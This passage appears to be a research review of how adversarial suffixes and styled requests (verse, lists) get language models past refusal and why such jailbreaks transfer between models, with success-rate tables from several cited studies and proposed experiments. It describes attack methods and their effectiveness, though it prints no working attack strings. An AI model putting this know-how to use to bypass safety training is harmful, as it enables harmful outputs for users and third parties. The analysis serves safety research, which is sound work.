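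A model's attention to the style of a request does not by itself determine whether its answer is safe. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to harmful requests 46.9% of the time when they were written in verse, compared with 10.4% for prose. They also found that the model's attention patterns indicated the form of the request much more clearly than the safety of the answer.

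Nonsense can also have a broad effect without controlling the exact answer. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) searched for instructions unrelated to the task and tested them on models including Qwen3.5-27B. On a set of hard science questions, the best gibberish instructions gave that model an accuracy of 55.2%, about the same as readable but irrelevant ones (54.4%). When the goal was to make the model always choose option A, the readable instructions succeeded 99.7% of the time and the gibberish 56.7%. However, a language model wrote this gibberish without using gradients, and kept some English to specify the answer's format. A gradient-based search might find nonsense that controls the answer more precisely.

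### When a style becomes evidence of harmlessness

A style can weaken refusal because of what the model saw in training. If nearly all requests for lists in the training data are harmless, asking for a list is evidence that a request is harmless, but an attacker can phrase any request that way. The non-robust-feature explanation requires this kind of predictive but fragile pattern. Xiao and colleagues studied the OLMo models, whose fine-tuning data are public, and found that the style wordings that got past refusal overlapped more with those data than the wordings that failed to get past it.

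They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 harmless list-style examples, which raised its rate of answering harmful list-style requests by 28.0 percentage points. The same experiment with poems raised the rate for harmful poem-style requests by 39.4 points. With 50 refusals in the matching style added to the training data, the style was no longer a reliable sign of harmlessness, and both rates ended slightly below where they had started. Refusals in assorted styles worked about as well for lists but left a 16.6-point rise for poems.

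An optimized suffix might exaggerate such a cue. A plain sentence asking for numbered points would be the comparison, corresponding to the real egg. An experimenter could find the direction that separates requests with such a sentence from requests without it, then measure how far the suffix moves the model's activations along that direction. If limiting the activation along that direction to the highest level that plain requests reach made the model refuse again, the suffix would be exaggerating a cue that is useful on ordinary text, and both explanations would be right.

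## Suffixes that work on more than one model

Some suffixes optimized on one model also get past refusal in other models, which is called transfer. A suffix that exploited a quirk of only the first model would not transfer, so the models must have something in common that the suffix exploits. Each explanation of adversarial suffixes gives a different account of what that is.

### Transfer to commercial models in 2023

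Zou and colleagues reported transfer when they introduced GCG, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They searched for a single suffix that worked on 25 harmful requests in two open models at once, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. They did this twice, then made a third suffix with two Guanaco models added to the search. Finally, they tried the suffixes on 388 new requests in commercial models whose internals they could not see. These are the percentages of requests that succeeded:

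| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the last row, a request counts as a success if any of the three suffixes worked, or if all three joined together did. This measures what an attacker could achieve with several tries, so it overstates how well a typical suffix transfers. The PaLM 2 figures are also inflated, because the researchers generated eight answers to each request and counted a success if any complied. If each answer had a 5% chance of being harmful, the request would count as a success about a third of the time.

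Even so, the suffixes did far better than the plain words "Sure, here's" on every model except Claude 2. They also transferred to models that tokenize text differently from Vicuna, so they did not depend on one model's exact tokens.

Longer searches did not always improve transfer. In one run, success on other models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, while the score on the source models levelled off. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting to peculiarities of the source models. Joining the three suffixes raised success on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it to 24.2% on GPT-4, which more often responded to the long string by asking for clarification. The drop on GPT-4 came from its failure to understand the input, although it resembles the declining side of a peak-shift curve, where the response falls as the stimulus grows.

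Zou and colleagues suggested that the suffixes transferred well to the GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. In another comparison, suffixes made on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's answers transferred better than suffixes from other sources. That result is an average over several commercial models, so it does not show that the advantage was specific to Claude.

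### Models that resisted transferred suffixes

Transfer was much less reliable in later work. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested 13 open models and measured how much each suffix raised the success rate compared with the request alone. They made new suffixes on the same combinations of source models as Zou and colleagues. The suffixes transferred to a few models, such as MPT-7B-Chat and Koala-7B, but the average gain was close to zero in all six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families. Two other attack methods gave similarly inconsistent results.

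Developers trained those six models with preference optimization, which uses judgements about which answers are better. They trained the other seven on example answers. Many of those seven refuse plain harmful requests, but they were much easier to attack with suffixes.

Meade and colleagues used stricter methods than Zou and colleagues. They judged answers with a classifier instead of searching for refusal phrases, and they let the search run for up to 24 hours, which may have caused more overfitting. To check whether these differences mattered, they repeated part of the original experiment with its original settings. They got similar results for the four models that both studies tested, and again found no transfer to Llama 2. They concluded that the results differ mainly because the two studies tested different models. However, the replication supports the original transfer result less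 than it might seem to, because the search had used three of those four models, all except MPT-7B-Chat.

Suffixes did not reliably transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, which share a developer and a training method. The failure of suffixes made on the 13B version is only weak evidence against explanations based on what models have in common, because those suffixes raised the success rate on the 13B version itself by only 4 percentage points on average.

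Meade and colleagues gave little weight to their own results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI could have patched these models against known suffixes or added filters that outsiders cannot see.

### What each explanation predicts

If suffixes work through non-robust features, they transfer because models trained on similar data learn the same predictive but fragile patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues argued for image classifiers. Transfer should then be strongest between models with similar training data. The success of suffixes optimized on Vicuna against the GPT models fits this prediction, but training on the same answers could also lead models to share features and arrange them similarly.

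Supernormal stimuli can transfer too. The red rod, for example, attracted the chicks of two gull species. For a suffix to transfer in this way, both models need to have the exaggerated feature, the suffix has to raise it in both, and both need to respond to it with a similar slope. Suppose that a model complies when

*bx* − *t* > 0

where *x* is the value of a feature that promotes compliance, *b* is the slope of the response and *t* is the strength of the model's tendency to refuse. Suppose also that *x* never exceeds 4 on ordinary text and that a suffix raises it to 8 in every model.

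| Model | Slope *b* | Tendency to refuse *t* | Result at *x* = 4 | Result at *x* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.0 | 6 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| Similar model | 0.9 | 6 | −2.4 | 1.2 |
| Model with a flatter response | 0.5 | 6 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| More cautious model | 1.0 | 10 | −6.0 | −2.0 |

The suffix works on the first two models, but only with the exaggerated value. It fails on the other two for different reasons, and you can't identify those reasons from the success rate alone. Raising *x* to 11 would make the suffix work on the more cautious model, but not on the one with the flatter response.

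On this explanation, suffixes that exaggerate the feature more should transfer better, unless models respond less strongly once the exaggeration passes some point. The explanation therefore does not easily explain why transfer fell late in the search by Zou and colleagues. The search may have stopped exaggerating the shared feature and started exploiting quirks of the source models, or it may have pushed the feature past the point where other models respond most. Measuring the feature at each stage of the search would show which happened.

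A third prediction, based on superposition (the storage of more features than a network has dimensions), is that a suffix should transfer between models whose features overlap in the same way, because it would have the same side effects in both.

All three explanations predict some transfer, so finding it does not favour any of them. It does count against the idea that every suffix exploits a bug in one particular model, as Nakkiran's images did. Suffixes that fail to transfer might exploit such bugs, but the second model might also refuse more readily.

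### From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, and back

Ball and colleagues compared transfer in both directions between two small models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (3 billion). Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which they describe as the more aligned model, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen 2.5's suffixes did on Llama 3.2.

The supernormal explanation predicts this asymmetry, but so do the others. Under the supernormal explanation, a suffix strong enough to work on a cautious model should also work on a less cautious one with the same feature, whereas a suffix that barely works on the less cautious model should fail on the more cautious one. The other explanations predict the asymmetry because Qwen is easier to attack in general, as the regressions within each model suggested.

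A fairer comparison is between transferred suffixes and those made on the target model. A typical suffix from Llama 3.2 had a fitted chance of success on Qwen of about 0.15%, compared with about 3% for a typical suffix made on Qwen. The comparison is rough because each regression defines a typical suffix by its own averages, but it suggests that the suffixes lost most of their effectiveness when transferred.

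Ball and colleagues also tested whether suffix push, the distance a suffix moves a request away from refusal, predicts success across models. They used 9,900 request-suffix pairs in each direction:

| Measure | Llama 3.2 to Qwen | Qwen to Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.34 | −0.99 (not reliable) |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.53 | 1.59 (not reliable) |
| Value before the suffix | −1.26 | −1.64 (not reliable) |

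From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8, which raises the chance for a typical suffix from 0.15% to 0.59%. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, there were too few successes to estimate the effect, so the negative coefficient is not good evidence that push hurts. That regression put the chance of success for a typical suffix at less than one in ten billion, a sign that it was fitted to very little useful data.

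The first column resembles the pattern for Qwen's own suffixes, where push also had the largest coefficient. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 therefore seem to work on Qwen in much the same way as its own. This fits the idea that the two models share a feature, but a successful suffix could also move Qwen away from refusal without using a shared feature. A more specific test would measure each suffix's push in both models. If the suffixes that push hardest in Llama 3.2 also push hardest in Qwen, the two models respond to them alike. Even then, the push values could stay within the range of ordinary harmless requests, as they would if the suffixes were mimics rather than supernormal stimuli.

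### Models with similar representations

A larger study compared models by how they represent ordinary text. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. These models form 380 pairs, counting each direction separately. Each model answered 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests.

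To measure similarity, the researchers gave two models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's activations. The similarity of the two models is

number of neighbour pairs in both models / number in at least one model

If two models share 67 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, their two lists for a prompt contain 133 different neighbours, and their similarity is 67/133, or about 0.5. The researchers rarely saw higher values. The measure ignores how each model orients its activations, so two models can have a high similarity even if they represent a feature along different directions.

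Each jailbreak prompt was used to generate ten answers, and each answer was scored from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. The average score measured the prompt's strength on the source model, and the highest score determined whether it succeeded on the target. The measure of how well strength on the source predicted success on the target is the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed, so 0.5 means no better than chance.

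Prediction was good for every pair of highly similar models and for some dissimilar pairs, so good prediction did not require similarity. The relationship between model similarity and prediction was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Ball and colleagues found that similarity between requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one request worked on another within the same model.

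Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, but their main result applies only loosely to gibberish suffixes. Most of the jailbreaks used readable text, such as role play or appeals to authority, or encoded the request. Only two of the types they list, about 6% of the prompts, were GCG suffixes, and both were ready-made strings from earlier work. The researchers did not report results by type, so the correlation could hold for readable jailbreaks but not for gibberish.

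Similar models may also have similar abilities. One jailbreak encodes the request in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, so it can work only on models that can decode base64. It could work on two models because both have this ability, even if they don't share a weakness in how they represent harmful requests.

When Angell and colleagues made one model's representations more like another's, jailbreaks transferred better between them, including GCG suffixes in three pairs of models. For gibberish suffixes, this is better evidence than the correlation. But the result fits all three explanations, because more similar models could share more predictive patterns, respond more similarly to the same feature, or arrange their features more similarly.

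The study also found that a single answer is a poor measure of success. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores for ten answers from the same model ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. Meade and colleagues sampled only the most likely answer to each prompt, so they may have missed suffixes that work some of the time. But counting the best of ten answers makes success much more likely. A prompt with a 20% chance of success per try has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

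### How overlapping features make a network vulnerable

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks on artificial data so that they could study superposition with every feature visible. One network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

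The extra storage comes at the cost of interference. If feature *i* has strength *aᵢ* and direction *vᵢ*, a network that reads feature *j* along its direction gets

*aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ*(*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*)

where the sum runs over all the other features. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. A feature with a strength of 1 therefore produces a false reading of 0.31 for each of its neighbours. The network can filter out small false readings, for example by ignoring everything below 0.4. This works as long as features rarely occur together. An attacker who activates both neighbours of an absent feature creates a false reading of 0.62, which gets through.

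This attack can work without either neighbour exceeding its natural strength. The combination is unnatural, but the false reading of 0.62 is ordinary for a feature that often reaches 1, so the attack is mimicry at the feature it targets. With thousands of features, however, small false readings could add up to a value far beyond the natural range.

Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence that superposition makes networks easier to attack. Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with networks that had 20 dimensions for 100 features. They made the features rarer, which caused the networks to store more of them. Vulnerability correlated with the number of features per dimension at 0.99. When they used a more standard attack, vulnerability again rose overall but dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, so the features' arrangement evidently matters as well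 as their number.

In the last stage of ResNet18, an image classifier, an ordinary picture activated about 126 sparse autoencoder features, while a picture altered by a strong attack activated about 351. This increase would be expected if the attack worked through many overlapping features. But a picture altered by a weaker, one-step attack activated only 128. The counts also don't measure how strongly each feature responded, so some responses could have been exaggerated as well.

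### Why the arrangement matters for transfer

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested whether superposition can explain transfer. They trained small networks to pick the class with the most evidence, given a list of numbers that each measure the evidence for one class. The network compresses this list into fewer numbers than there are classes, so the classes' directions have to overlap, and then scores each class along its own direction.

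They proved that the most efficient way to raise the score of class 2 relative to class 1 is to change the evidence for each class *i* in proportion to

*vᵢ* · (*v*₂ − *v*₁)

The attack can therefore change the evidence for a third class that seems unrelated to the other two. Attacks found by gradient search closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97.

Suppose class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1) and class 3 has (0.71, −0.71). The formula lowers the evidence for class 1 by 1, raises it for class 2 by 1, and lowers it for class 3 by 1.41. The table shows how much the same change helps class 2 overtake class 1 in networks that place class 3 elsewhere:

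| Direction of class 3 | Effect of changing classes 1 and 2 | Effect of changing class 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, −0.71), the source | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (−0.71, 0.71) | 2 | −2 | 0 |

All three networks represent the same classes, but the attack loses half its effect in the second and all of it in the third. Rotating every direction in the source network by the same angle would not change these results, because the dot products between the directions would stay the same. An attack can therefore transfer between networks that use different directions, provided the directions are arranged the same way relative to each other.

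Stevinson and colleagues then changed how evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less, which leaves fewer possible arrangements. For each kind of data, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points and compared all 45 pairs. (The similarity figures are for networks with six classes and two dimensions.)

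| Evidence in the training data | Similarity of the arrangements | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each class | 0.18 | 5% |
| Linked between pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Linked across all classes | 0.92 | 98% |

The first row is a problem for the simplest version of the non-robust-feature explanation. These networks learned the same task from the same kind of data, yet attacks on one hardly ever transferred to another. A defender could reply that networks with different arrangements learned different fragile patterns, and that the experiment shows when networks learn the same ones.

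When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary.

### Evidence beyond toy networks

For real image classifiers, the evidence is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of several classifiers and measured how the classes overlapped there. In one example, an attack that changed the predicted class from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps predicted these side effects well when the layer was narrow. With ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 for a layer of two dimensions, but only 0.16 for a layer of ten.

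As the layer widened from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but the classifiers' accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy should have risen much more if overlap in this layer were the main cause of vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues use these accuracies to argue that the vulnerability does not come from a general lack of capacity. The figures also suggest that attacks could exploit other weaknesses, perhaps including overlaps in earlier layers.

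Classifiers trained from different random starting points developed similar overlaps, with classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, close together. Attacks should transfer between such classifiers, but the transfer rates of 5% to 98% were measured in the toy networks. The similarity disappeared when training started from a classifier that had already learned from millions of other images. That classifier reached nearly perfect accuracy, and the order of its classes varied at random from run to run. More capable models may therefore not always converge on the same arrangement.

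Language models have superposition too. Llama 3 8B, for example, computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions, so the tokens' directions have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues, Gorton and Lewis, and Stevinson and colleagues changed superposition directly only in toy networks and in layers added to image classifiers. They did not test whether the overlaps in language models make adversarial suffixes work or transfer, so superposition remains a plausible hypothesis for suffixes.

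The language models in these transfer results were released in 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are a poor guide to how well suffixes transfer between 2026 models. But the reasons some suffixes transferred may still apply.

### Results that would favour each explanation

An experimenter could isolate the effect of superposition by training several copies of a small language model on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Sparse autoencoders could be used to find matching features across the copies, and the experimenter could then compare the dot products between features within each copy. If suffixes transferred mainly between copies with similar overlaps, even though all the copies had learned the same features and behaviour, that would support superposition as the explanation for transfer. If they transferred equally well between all the copies, the arrangement of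 features would matter less than the toy networks suggest.

Testing for non-robust features requires changing the data instead. Suppose a suffix seems to work by imitating the wording of requests for lists. An experimenter could train one model on data where such wording reliably precedes helpful answers, and another on data where refusals follow it often enough to make the wording uninformative, as Xiao and colleagues did with plain styles. A suffix made on a third model that relies on the wording should transfer to the first model but not the second. A relabelling test would add evidence. A new model trained on text altered by transferable suffixes should learn a pattern that also helps it with ordinary text, and it should learn less from suffixes that work on only one model.

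Testing the supernormal explanation requires measuring the same feature in the source and target models. Suffixes that push the feature further beyond its natural range in the source should also do so in the target, and should succeed more often on the target until the response levels off or falls. Holding the feature within its natural range should restore refusal in both models. If suffixes that left the feature within that range transferred just as well to equally cautious models, exaggeration would not explain the transfer.
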